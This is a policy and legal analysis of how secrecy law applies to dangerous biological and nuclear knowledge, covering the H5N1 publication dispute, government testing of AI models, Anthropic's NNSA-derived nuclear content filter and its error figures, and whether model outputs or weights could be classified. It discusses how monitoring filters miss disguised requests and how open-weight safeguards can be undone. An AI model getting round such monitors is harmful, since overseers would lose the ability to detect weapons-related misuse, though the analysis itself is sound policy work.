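As with cryptography, no American statute makes knowledge about biological or chemical weapons secret from the moment someone produces it. Officials can classify such knowledge under the executive order, but only if the government owns, produced or controls it. Congress has mostly restricted dangerous materials instead. Laboratories need federal approval to hold certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. A biologist who learns how to make a virus more dangerous may therefore face very few rules about describing the discovery, even if strict rules govern handling the virus.

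### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu began infecting people in 1997. It rarely spreads from person to person, but by February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). Scientists did not know whether the virus could ever spread easily among people.

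The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two teams to investigate, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the other by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. By 2011 both had made versions of the virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for humans. Kawaoka submitted his paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Fouchier sent his to the American journal *Science*.

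The NIH did not realize how sensitive the results were until the teams submitted their papers. The government then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In late 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit details that would let others repeat the experiments. It also urged the government to find a way to share those details with scientists and health officials who needed them.

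The Department of Health and Human Services endorsed this advice but had no authority over the journals. It had already failed once to persuade a journal not to publish a paper. Both journals chose to wait. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The plan to share the details selectively soon met objections and practical problems. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favored full publication, partly because countries that supplied virus samples might stop doing so if they could not see the results. Ken Berns, a member of the NSABB, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials "couldn't make redaction work". No good international system existed for passing on the details, and no agency was willing to take on the job.

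The board reversed itself in March 2012, after Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term and might help health officials spot dangerous strains, and that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters considered Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling". They also expected less benefit from publication, because they doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Both papers appeared in 2012.

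### Directive 189 and the limits of classification

Federal policy on publishing university research comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Ronald Reagan issued in September 1985. Officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the problem. The directive covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

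Under the directive, the results of this research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government is to classify them. Agencies must consider classification before they award a grant or contract and must review the work periodically afterward. They may not otherwise restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it. A later Defense Department memo, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), called classification "the only appropriate mechanism".

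Imperiale and Casadevall, who had both served on the NSABB, write in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) that the government had only two options for the bird flu papers: allow full publication or classify them. They write that classification was unfeasible because the teams had worked in an unclassified setting.

The practical obstacles were large. Fouchier had announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and his laboratory, like Silex's in Australia, was beyond the direct reach of American classification. The legal position is less clear. The directive allows classification after a grant has begun, and the government could have argued that research it paid for was produced on its behalf. But people without clearances already knew the results, and officials would have had to persuade them to keep quiet. If the papers had contained new information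 on nuclear weapon design, the government could have argued that the information was secret even before anyone reviewed it, and sought an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act.

In March 2012 the government adopted a policy meant to identify such research earlier. Agencies had to review the work they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of experiment. If they could not otherwise reduce the risk enough, they were to consider asking for voluntary redactions, classifying the research or ending its funding. The NIH reviewed 381 outside projects and found ten that raised serious concerns.

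The policy would have covered both bird flu projects, but not the same experiments done with private money. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) found that the 2024 version had the same limit, and that extending it to private research would require new regulations or legislation. This is a large gap, since the government funded only about 53 percent of the country's basic research and 39 percent of its applied research, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 figures.

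Journals can still withhold details on their own initiative. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a paper on an apparently new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, because existing antiserum did not seem to work against it. Later research showed that the antiserum did work. Imperiale and Casadevall consider the decision responsible given the apparent threat, but point out that withholding the sequence delayed the checks that could have corrected the mistake. *Nature*'s editors decided after the bird flu dispute not to redact key details from future papers or limit access to them.

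### The Dutch export license

The Dutch government had a legal power that American officials lacked. European Union rules require a license to export some sensitive technology, including technical information, but exempt fundamental research. Dutch officials decided that Fouchier needed a license to send his revised paper to *Science*. Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for foreign trade, thought the government could block publication by refusing the license, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*.

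Fouchier at first resisted applying for the export license, but he then applied and received it. The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* reports that he could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He claimed that the work was fundamental research, which was not entirely consistent with his also describing it as a search for ways to prevent or treat bird flu. This difficulty is common in biology, where the same experiment can answer a basic question and have an obvious use.

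The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in July 2015, reasoning that the center had no case because Fouchier had already received the license. The appeals court did not decide whether his paper was fundamental research, so it remained unclear whether other Dutch scientists in his position would need a license.

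### What testers publish about AI models

AI developers and governments now test whether models can help people with dangerous biology and chemistry. The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure a model's knowledge rather than how well it refuses requests. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

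CAISI publishes some of its results. In July 2026 it released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, about a Chinese open-weight model. Testers asked the model sensitive biology questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. It answered more often than the American models they tested and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI kept the questions private. It published scores for hacking, software, mathematics and general science, but none for the ability to help make biological or chemical weapons.

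Publishing refusal rates helps developers and customers see which safeguards are weak. It does not reveal how to make a weapon, but it shows malicious users which models are more likely to answer. For an open-weight model, the rates also understate the danger, because anyone who downloads the weights can undo the training that makes it refuse.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more about what models can do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests in which models answer chemistry and biology questions, write laboratory protocols and troubleshoot experiments. On the question sets, human experts scored 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology. AISI found that the best models had far surpassed them in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. These scores show that models have expert knowledge, but the institute acknowledges that a laboratory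 scientist contributes more than knowledge.

Companies usually describe their own tests in a model report, also called a system card, which they publish when they release a model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several of these reports with STREAM, a reporting standard with 23 criteria. Sixteen of the criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. But the description of a single test usually met far fewer.

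Some developers also let outside testers publish their results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model that the company released to selected organizations in June 2026. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the tests, and the model did very well on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. In other pre-release tests, SecureBio found that an OpenAI model scored 52 percent on a virology test, higher than every human expert who had taken it.

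That virology test leaves out overtly hazardous material, which makes its results easier to publish. But it therefore measures skills that might help someone make a weapon, and only indirectly the ability to make one. A more direct test would be more informative but harder to discuss in public. For now, CAISI decides which of its own questions to keep private, and companies largely decide how much detail to put in their reports, neither of which requires classification.

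### Classifying a finding about an unclassified answer

Under the executive order's government-control test, officials have no clear basis for classifying what a company's model tells a customer about biology, but they can classify a government tester's conclusion about the same answer. A CAISI tester might conclude that the answer would save a novice months of work, and officials might fear that disclosing this would help terrorists choose a model. Classifying the conclusion would not make the model itself any less dangerous.

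In March 2012, intelligence officials gave the NSABB a classified briefing on the risk that someone would misuse the bird flu research, although the papers themselves were unclassified. Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, described the briefing at a U.S. Senate hearing the following month (*Senate Hearing 112-535*). He could not give details, but said many members had come away thinking that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk and that withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences. He thought the briefing had greatly affected the board's decision.

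The members could not check what they heard. The briefing was classified as secret, and officials told them the supporting evidence was classified at a higher level. Keim said the board's scientists "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, criticized the briefing in a letter that later leaked. Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the research, disagreed and said he trusted the Director of National Intelligence to tell them what they needed to know.

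Keim's account suggests that a secret assessment can strongly influence people who cannot test it. An AI company might be in a worse position than the board if officials asked it to delay a model because of a classified finding. Employees without clearances could not hear even a summary, and might have to fix a problem that nobody could describe to them. NIST did not say in its May 2026 announcement whether officials had classified any of CAISI's findings.

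### Proposals to restrict biological data

Some researchers want to limit access to certain biological data before developers can train AI models on it. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had agreed on limits for some genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modeled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, with stricter access rules at each level. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield et al., 2026) proposes that governments, research funders and other organizations restrict a narrow set of pathogen data, leave almost everything else open and regularly reassess the limits.

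The main concern is data that links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or whether it escapes immunity. A model trained on such data could make it easier to design a dangerous pathogen, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Restricting the data has an advantage over filtering a model's answers, because removing a safeguard can't recover what the model never learned. This matters most for open-weight models. However, restricting data works only if developers can't get equivalent data elsewhere, and much biological data is already public.

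A complementary proposal would control access to the finished tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends sorting tools by risk and checking that users of the riskier ones have a legitimate purpose. This would leave the data open to other researchers, but could not control copies of a tool that its developer had already released.

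The strongest reason for caution about data controls is that people responding to an epidemic may urgently need the same information. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise praises both proposals, asks how the five levels would have worked early in that outbreak. An emergency exception might help, but officials would have to apply it within days, while they still knew little about the virus. It is also unclear how much data the controls would need to cover. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports tiered access but calls it an open question whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough.

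Someone would also have to store the data, decide who may see it and deal with researchers abroad. In 2012 no agency was willing to do a similar job for two papers, and a permanent system would be much larger. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might overcome such difficulties, and suggested the existing system for vetting people who handle select agents as a possible model.

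Directive 189 may be a further obstacle in the United States. A federal agency that required grant recipients to restrict unclassified data from fundamental research would seem to be imposing a control that the directive forbids without a statute. The White House could change the directive, but new grant conditions would still not cover a company that produced data with its own money. Making such a company restrict its data would probably take new legislation.

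## Government nuclear testing of Claude

Anthropic wanted to find out whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, so it turned to the NNSA, which began testing them in April 2024. An outside group such as SecureBio can write and mark a virology test because virologists publish most of what they know, but nuclear weapon designers publish very little. The NNSA's experts know the right answers but aren't allowed to share them. The public has learned almost nothing about the NNSA's results, and Anthropic continued to sell Claude in the meantime.

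### Why Anthropic could not mark the answers itself

A language model can write fluently about bomb design and be badly wrong. Only someone who knows how real weapons work can reliably spot the errors, and most of that knowledge is Restricted Data. Hiring retired weapons scientists would only partly help. They could recognize a correct answer, but confirming it to an employer without a clearance might disclose Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act's disclosure offense covers former government staff.

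Other developers have the same difficulty. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, explains that much of the important information about nuclear security is sensitive or classified. Without it, developers struggle to design good tests or decide what result should count as dangerous.

A company can still test some of a model's nuclear knowledge without government secrets. For its o1 model, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear weapons to question a version that had not been trained to refuse requests. It screened the specialists for industry and government experience. OpenAI also gave its models 222 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as reactor physics, enrichment and the theft of nuclear material, and the finished o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20 percent. Another 87 questions required expert and tacit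 knowledge.

Tests like these show whether a model has learned nuclear engineering, but they are much less useful for finding out whether it has worked out a secret. Question writers without access to secrets do not know the answer, and those with access may not share the answer with the company.

### Testing in a Top Secret environment

The arrangement became public in November 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run through February 2025. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

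NNSA staff did the red-teaming. They could not safely have used Claude's public website, because an expert's questions can reveal secrets. The expert may assume an unpublished fact, or keep asking about a detail that an outsider would think unimportant. On the public service, such questions would have gone to a company's servers, where employees without clearances might read them. The testers' reactions to the answers would have been at least as sensitive, since they would have shown which answers were right.

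The supervisors of the Nth Country Experiment had dealt with a similar problem by communicating only in writing. The NNSA could instead bring a copy of Claude into a place where its staff could discuss secrets. Claude needed no security clearance, and it could answer questions there without its developer seeing the conversation.

The government can easily classify its own testers' transcripts, but as far as outsiders can tell, the testing did not change the status of the commercial models. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so customers were already using it while the NNSA was testing it in secret. No official publicly suggested that its weights had become classified or that Anthropic should withdraw it. This is useful evidence of how officials behave, but outsiders do not know whether Claude produced anything alarming, so it does not show how they would respond if it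 did.

#### What came back to Anthropic

Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, but Axios reported that the company planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. If so, at least some of the findings must have been in a form that people outside the Top Secret environment could see.

A technical post by Anthropic from August 2025 gives the best public account of what the company received. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of "nuclear risk indicators", meaning signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon. The agency also supplied example prompts and later checked whether Anthropic's software was labeling conversations correctly. Anthropic's engineers could learn from this which subjects to watch, but not necessarily how well Claude had answered questions about them.

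Like the biosecurity board that heard a classified briefing on bird flu in 2012, Anthropic could therefore act on the government's judgment but had little means of checking it. But it could see, as the board could not, whether software based on that judgment flagged sensible things.

### The 2024 national security memorandum

The NNSA began working with Anthropic before any president had ordered such testing in detail. In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that would have made such testing routine. It directed the Energy Department, acting mainly through the NNSA, to try within 120 days to develop a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The department was to coordinate with the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI.

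The memorandum called for facilities able to run both classified and unclassified tests, and it expressly allowed the classified tests to use Restricted Data and secret information about threats. It also directed the Department to create and maintain automated tests and to build an interface for human red-teaming. Automated tests are particularly valuable here because few people are qualified to ask the questions, and developers release new models every few months. But an automated test needs a written answer key, and a key to questions about weapon design would be so sensitive that the test could run only in a classified facility.

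The 120 days ran out in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office. Axios had already written that it was unclear whether the testing partnerships would survive the change of president. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 and ordered a review of what agencies had done under it. The memorandum was separate from that order, and it is unclear whether its instructions on nuclear testing of AI still bind the Energy Department.

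The testing continued until at least August 2025, when Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with other developers also support testing in classified environments. (The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Anthropic (2026).) But these arrangements are voluntary. If the memorandum has lapsed, the NNSA could probably stop testing without violating any instruction, and the public might not find out.

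### The nuclear content filter

Anthropic used the NNSA's list to build a content filter that tries to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is controlled but not classified, so the agency limits who may have it, but recipients do not need security clearances. If it had been classified, most of Anthropic's engineers could not have worked on the filter.

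Anthropic describes how it and the NNSA developed the filter together:

1. NNSA experts drew up the indicators, using what they had learned from red-teaming Claude.
2. Anthropic turned the list into software that scores conversations in real time.
3. Anthropic used the NNSA's example prompts to generate synthetic test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the filter.
4. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels.
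5. Anthropic adjusted the filter in response and repeated the process.

Anthropic created more than 300 synthetic test prompts to protect its users' privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Using synthetic prompts also meant that the NNSA did not have to hand over questions from its secret tests.

The filter raises a small secrecy problem. Each time NNSA experts confirm that a prompt belongs in the "concerning" group, they reveal something about what the government considers sensitive, which the no-comment policy tries to prevent. Someone who could see which messages triggered the filter might reconstruct parts of the list by trial and error. The risk is probably tolerable, because the Energy Department already publishes the general kinds of nuclear information it presumes to be classified, and calling a subject concerning does not confirm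 that any particular statement about it is true.

#### What the error figures show

News coverage mostly gave the filter's accuracy as 96 percent. Anthropic's post breaks this down further:

| Result on the synthetic prompts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Concerning prompts that the filter flagged | 94.8% |
| Concerning prompts that it missed | 5.2% |
| Harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged | 0 |
| All prompts that it labeled correctly | 96.2% |

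The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. Axios corrected *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* after the article reported that the 5.2 percent were harmless conversations the filter had wrongly flagged, when they were harmful ones it had missed.

The share of concerning prompts, *h*, can also be estimated from these figures. The filter correctly classified 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and all of the harmless ones, so its overall accuracy was 0.948*h* + (1 − *h*). Setting this equal to 0.962 gives *h* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73 percent. A filter that flagged every prompt would therefore have scored about 73 percent, which is a fairer baseline than zero for judging the 96 percent.

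With 300 prompts, about 220 would have been concerning, and the filter would have missed 11 or 12 of them. Only about 80 would have been harmless. The lack of false alarms among those is encouraging, but even if they were a random sample of harmless conversations, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

That uncertainty matters because almost everyone who asks Claude about nuclear subjects is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is concerning and that the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. A filter can therefore do very well on a test in which most prompts are concerning and still give reviewers a lot of pointless work.

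Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. A person seriously trying to build a weapon would probably disguise the request or spread it over several conversations, and the 94.8 percent score does not measure how often the filter would catch that. Anthropic also repeatedly adjusted the filter after seeing test results, and does not say whether it reserved fresh prompts for the final measurement. If it did not, the score is probably somewhat too high.

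By August 2025 the filter was also monitoring a percentage of Claude's real traffic as an experiment. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it wrongly flagged some conversations about current affairs. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The filter also flagged messages from Anthropic's red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the filter was running. These real messages are a better test than the synthetic prompts in one respect, because nobody wrote them with the filter in mind. But Anthropic did not publish detection or false alarm rates for real traffic.

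None of these figures measure how much Claude knows. The filter could miss a dangerous request that Claude then refuses or answers wrongly, and it could flag a request that Claude could not have helped with.

### Whether there was anything to filter

Gault (2025) asked in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an October WIRED article, whether the plan would work. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks it addresses the wrong problem. She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization that often criticizes large AI companies. According to the institute's summary of her view, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is irrelevant if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon "security theater".

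Her premise is probably right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists the model's training data as public internet pages, non-public data from third parties and data-labeling services, material from users who had agreed to its use, and data Anthropic generated itself. None of this suggests that the company had classified documents. If the NNSA found little to worry about, that may be because Claude had never learned anything worrying, in which case the tests would reveal little about whether the safeguards work.

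But a model can produce a secret it has never read. Dobson and Selden worked out their weapon design from unclassified sources. Public sources also sometimes contain secrets, as the library at Los Alamos did, and a developer that collects text from all over the internet could easily pick some up without knowing it.

Anthropic's case is mainly about future models. Anthropic argues that companies need to monitor whether increasingly capable models can give users dangerous technical knowledge, and that a private company cannot assess this alone. On this view, the filter is worth having even if the Claude models of 2024 were harmless, because building one takes time and the next model may be able to provide more dangerous information. The filter can also flag a person who is trying to develop a weapon, whether or not Claude's answers are useful.

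This is a reasonable case for building the filter, though it does not establish that the filter prevents much harm. The NNSA's findings would help settle the argument. Khlaaf's objection is much weaker if the agency's experts saw Claude combine public facts into something sensitive. If the experts saw only textbook material and confident mistakes, she was right about those models. Anthropic has not disclosed which they saw, so outsiders have to argue from what they know about training data.

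The Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. The Forum concluded that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is obtaining nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge. It suggested that strengthening physical and computer security at nuclear sites might therefore do more good than focusing on what models can do. The Forum represents AI companies, which have an interest in this conclusion, but the National Security Archive reached much the same view about the Nth Country Experiment.

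The Forum's workshops covered theft and sabotage at civilian sites, partly because these subjects require less classified information than weapon design does. The experts still mentioned that a model could help plan attacks and deceive employees, and they worried that it could infer a site's weaknesses from scattered public facts, even if no single document reveals them. Classification by compilation rests on the same reasoning, but a model can compile the facts on request, so there may be no finished document for an official to review. The Forum suggests that the nuclear industry may have to reconsider how much it publishes, since its openness probably carried less risk when people had to request information and combine it by hand.

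### What system cards say about nuclear results

Anthropic's published reports used to include a short section on nuclear testing. Radiological and nuclear risks have their own heading in the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February. In the later card, the headings for chemical risks, radiological and nuclear risks, and biological tests are all on one page, while the biological results take up about ten. According to the card, the model did not cross the company's CBRN-4 threshold, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

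More recent reports contain less about nuclear testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, lists chemical and biological weapons as the only weapons its policy tests covered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has more than 200 pages and describes expert red-teaming, virology tests and an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, but it has no nuclear section. Anthropic's October summaries for three other models cover chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones.

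A change in Anthropic's own policy probably explains more than secrecy does. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what protections each requires. The version that took effect in May 2025 had thresholds for all four kinds of weapon, Anthropic said at the time. Version 3.0 replaced it on February 24, 2026, shortly after the Opus 4.6 card came out. The new version ties its protections to thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Anthropic's May 2026 revision again concerned those thresholds.

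The company may have decided that nuclear weapons are a smaller risk because the material is hard to get. It may also have been reluctant to keep a threshold it could not measure without the government. Both would be understandable, but as a result, the newer reports don't show how these far more capable models compare with the ones the NNSA tested in 2024.

OpenAI has made a similar change. It tested o1 under a framework that set risk levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates the models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and the ability to improve AI, but not on nuclear risk. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reports safer handling of harmful requests, including requests for help planning violent attacks. That result describes the model's behavior, and a model that reliably refuses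 harmful requests can still contain extensive knowledge.

Google has kept nuclear weapons in its policy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists nuclear and radiological information among the risks it covers, and version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* still groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading. The drawback of this grouping is that readers cannot tell from a single verdict how the model did on any one kind of weapon. A company that mostly tests biology could honestly report a result for the whole group.

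If the NNSA let companies publish whether each model passed, people looking for help with a weapon would know which model to try. Letting companies announce only reassuring results would reveal the same thing less directly, because readers would soon take silence about a new model as a warning. The NNSA could avoid this by publishing nothing about individual models and describing the general trend once a year, as Britain's AI Security Institute does for chemistry and biology. Even a general trend might reveal too much if the government had tested only one company's models.

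### Models trained on classified data

The government tested a copy of Claude on classified questions without training it on them. When a trained model processes a document to produce an answer, its weights stay the same. The secrets are in the document, the conversation and the computer's records, and deleting all of these would leave the model exactly as Anthropic delivered it.

Training on classified documents is different because it changes the weights. In 2026, the Defense Department was discussing plans for this, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The military already used commercial models on classified networks, for example to analyze targets in Iran, but those models could only read secret material and were not trained on it. Under the plan, companies such as OpenAI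 and xAI could train military versions of their models on secret material, including surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

The training would take place in data centers accredited for classified work, where the department would combine a copy of a company's model with its own data. The department would still own the data, and company employees would see them only rarely and with a clearance. Officials intended to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

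#### Why the copy is classified and the original is not

The company first copies the weights of the model it sells. Further training in the secure data center then adjusts the copy's weights so that it can answer questions the original could not. Someone with access to the copy may then be able to get classified facts out of it. The original remains unchanged on the company's servers.

Under the executive order, the trained copy should easily pass the government-control test, since the government owns the data and the company is making the copy for it. An official would not have to decide again that the contents are secret, because derivative classification would carry the documents' markings over to the copy. The commercial original does not pass the test, because the company made it for itself and used no government information.

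Even if the copy never repeated anything secret, officials would still have good reason to classify it. Nobody can confirm by examining the weights that they hold no secrets, and failing to extract a secret in testing does not prove that a more skillful person would fail too. Some training methods store the changes in a separate file and leave the original weights unchanged. Officials could then in principle classify only the added file, although anyone who ran it with the original weights would still have a classified system.

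If the training data included Restricted Data, the copy would also fall under the Atomic Energy Act. Such work might happen in a cloud computing environment that the NNSA (2026) announced on June 30, 2026. It was built with Amazon Web Services for Restricted Data classified at the Secret level, one step below Top Secret. It is the first cloud environment authorized to process such data across the NNSA's whole enterprise, and it connects laboratories, factories and other sites that had used separate systems.

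The cloud will also host the NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI that Trump began by executive order in November 2025. The NNSA's announcement mentions design, simulation and data analysis there, but not training a model on weapons data. If an AI system only searched or summarized the data, its weights would remain unclassified, but anything it wrote about a weapon design could be Restricted Data.

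#### Difficulties with a classified copy

Documents are in some respects easier to keep secret than models. Officials can give each person only the files needed for their job, but a model trained on many files may mix their contents in a single answer. An analyst with permission to read about one program might learn about another by asking the model. The department could train a separate model for each group of users, but this would cost more and leave each model with less data. It could instead restrict access to people cleared for all of the material.

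Declassifying a model would also be difficult. An official can black out a paragraph of an old report and release the rest, but no equally dependable method exists for removing particular facts from a model's weights. A model trained on thousands of classified documents would probably have to stay secret until all of them were declassified.

The company would have supplied most of what makes the copy useful, but few of its employees could examine the result, so it might be hard for them to fix a fault that appeared only in classified use. The company could also have trouble using what it learned from the work. If an engineer with a clearance discovered during the project that a certain training method worked unusually well, officials could try to classify the discovery on the grounds that the work was done for the government, even if the discovery had nothing to do with weapons.

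## A model that produces nuclear weapons design information

A model trained on classified documents is secret because of what the government put into it. The Atomic Energy Act might also apply to a model trained only on public text if, when asked how nuclear weapons work, it produces an accurate design principle that nobody has published. No court has applied the Act to such a case. The result would depend on whether the answer is Restricted Data, who has to decide that, and whether the person facing the government runs the model, released it, questioned it or tested it in an official capacity.

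### Whether the answer is Restricted Data

The answer almost certainly fits the statutory definition, which covers "all data concerning" the design of atomic weapons and makes no exception for data generated by machines. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model whose output explains how to build a nuclear bomb "may well be communicating restricted data", even if it only synthesized public sources. They rely on *The Progressive* case, which supports them fairly well here because the principle is unpublished, and Judge Warren found that some of Howard Morland's ideas were also unpublished.

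Accuracy probably matters more than authorship, since a fact is the same whether a physicist or a program derived it. But language models also confidently make false claims about weapons. A false claim about weapon design is neither a fact nor knowledge, and if it still counted as "data", invented weapon designs in fiction would be Restricted Data too. Whether a model's answer is Restricted Data therefore seems to depend on whether it is correct, which an ordinary user cannot check.

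The wording of the model's answer could also affect whether it is classified. The Department of Energy presumes that basic physics is unclassified and that "functional descriptions of nuclear explosives" are classified, and a design principle can look like either. It resembles basic physics when the model states it as a relationship between physical quantities, but if the model also explains what a weapon uses that relationship for, it has written a functional description. A curious user could prompt that explanation with a single follow-up question.

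### Who has to decide

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information "privately generated by persons in the United States". The Department of Energy's definition of "person" lists individuals, companies, institutions and governments, and does not mention software. A court would therefore have to attribute a model's answer either to the user who asked for it or to the model's developer. If the answer were attributed to the user, an answer to someone abroad would fall outside the rule, and the Director of the Office of Classification could decide instead. It would be odd for the procedure to depend on the user's location, which is a reason to attribute the answer to the developer.

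If the government already knows the principle, the principle has been Restricted Data all along and the model's answer is another copy of it. The Secretary may then have nothing to decide, and a trained official could mark the transcript as classified by looking the subject up in an existing guide. If the principle is also new to the government, as parts of the SILEX process were, the Secretary has to rule on it. People outside government cannot tell which case applies.

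The regulation could be read differently, since its section on private information makes no exception for things the government already knows. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would leave a long-standing weapons secret unclassified in the hands of anyone who worked it out independently, until the Secretary formally classified it.

A developer that lets the government test its model might also lose the protection of the Secretary's personal decision, which applies only to work done without a government contract. Part 1045 of the Department's rules defines a contractor broadly enough to include someone who has signed an "other agreement" with the government and is carrying it out. Answers the model gives during official tests might count as work under such an agreement, but the case for counting all its answers to ordinary customers would be weak.

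### Whether weights can be born secret

Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model might itself be born secret "from the moment the information was encoded in the model", or that only the weights responsible for the information might be.

The Department of Energy's regulation separates information from the matter that contains or reveals it. A model's weights are not facts about weapons, so they could not themselves be Restricted Data. But a file of weights could be classified matter if it contains or reveals a secret, because the regulation defines matter to include electronic data "regardless of physical form or characteristics". The distinction does little to protect a developer, because the Act's communication offense covers objects as well as information. It applies to any document, plan, model or instrument "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". Congress meant physical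 models, since "model" appears in a list with sketches and appliances.

It is harder to say when a set of weights contains a design principle. If a model memorized a passage from a leaked document in its training data, the weights contain that passage in a fairly ordinary sense. But a model might instead have learned only general physics and derive the principle through a long chain of reasoning when asked. Its weights did not contain the principle beforehand, just as a physics graduate who has never thought about bombs does not already know it.

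A prosecutor could still say that the second model "reveals" the principle. This argument would cover any model good enough at physics, whatever its training data, and the prosecutor would struggle to explain why it did not also cover textbooks. Classifying only the responsible weights would not help with a derived principle, since there may be no particular weights that produce it.

Zhang and Henderson also mention AI systems that do research on their own, using tools such as calculators and search engines. The principle might then exist only in the record of the system's work. The regulation is simpler to apply in that case, because the record would be classified matter and the weights would not.

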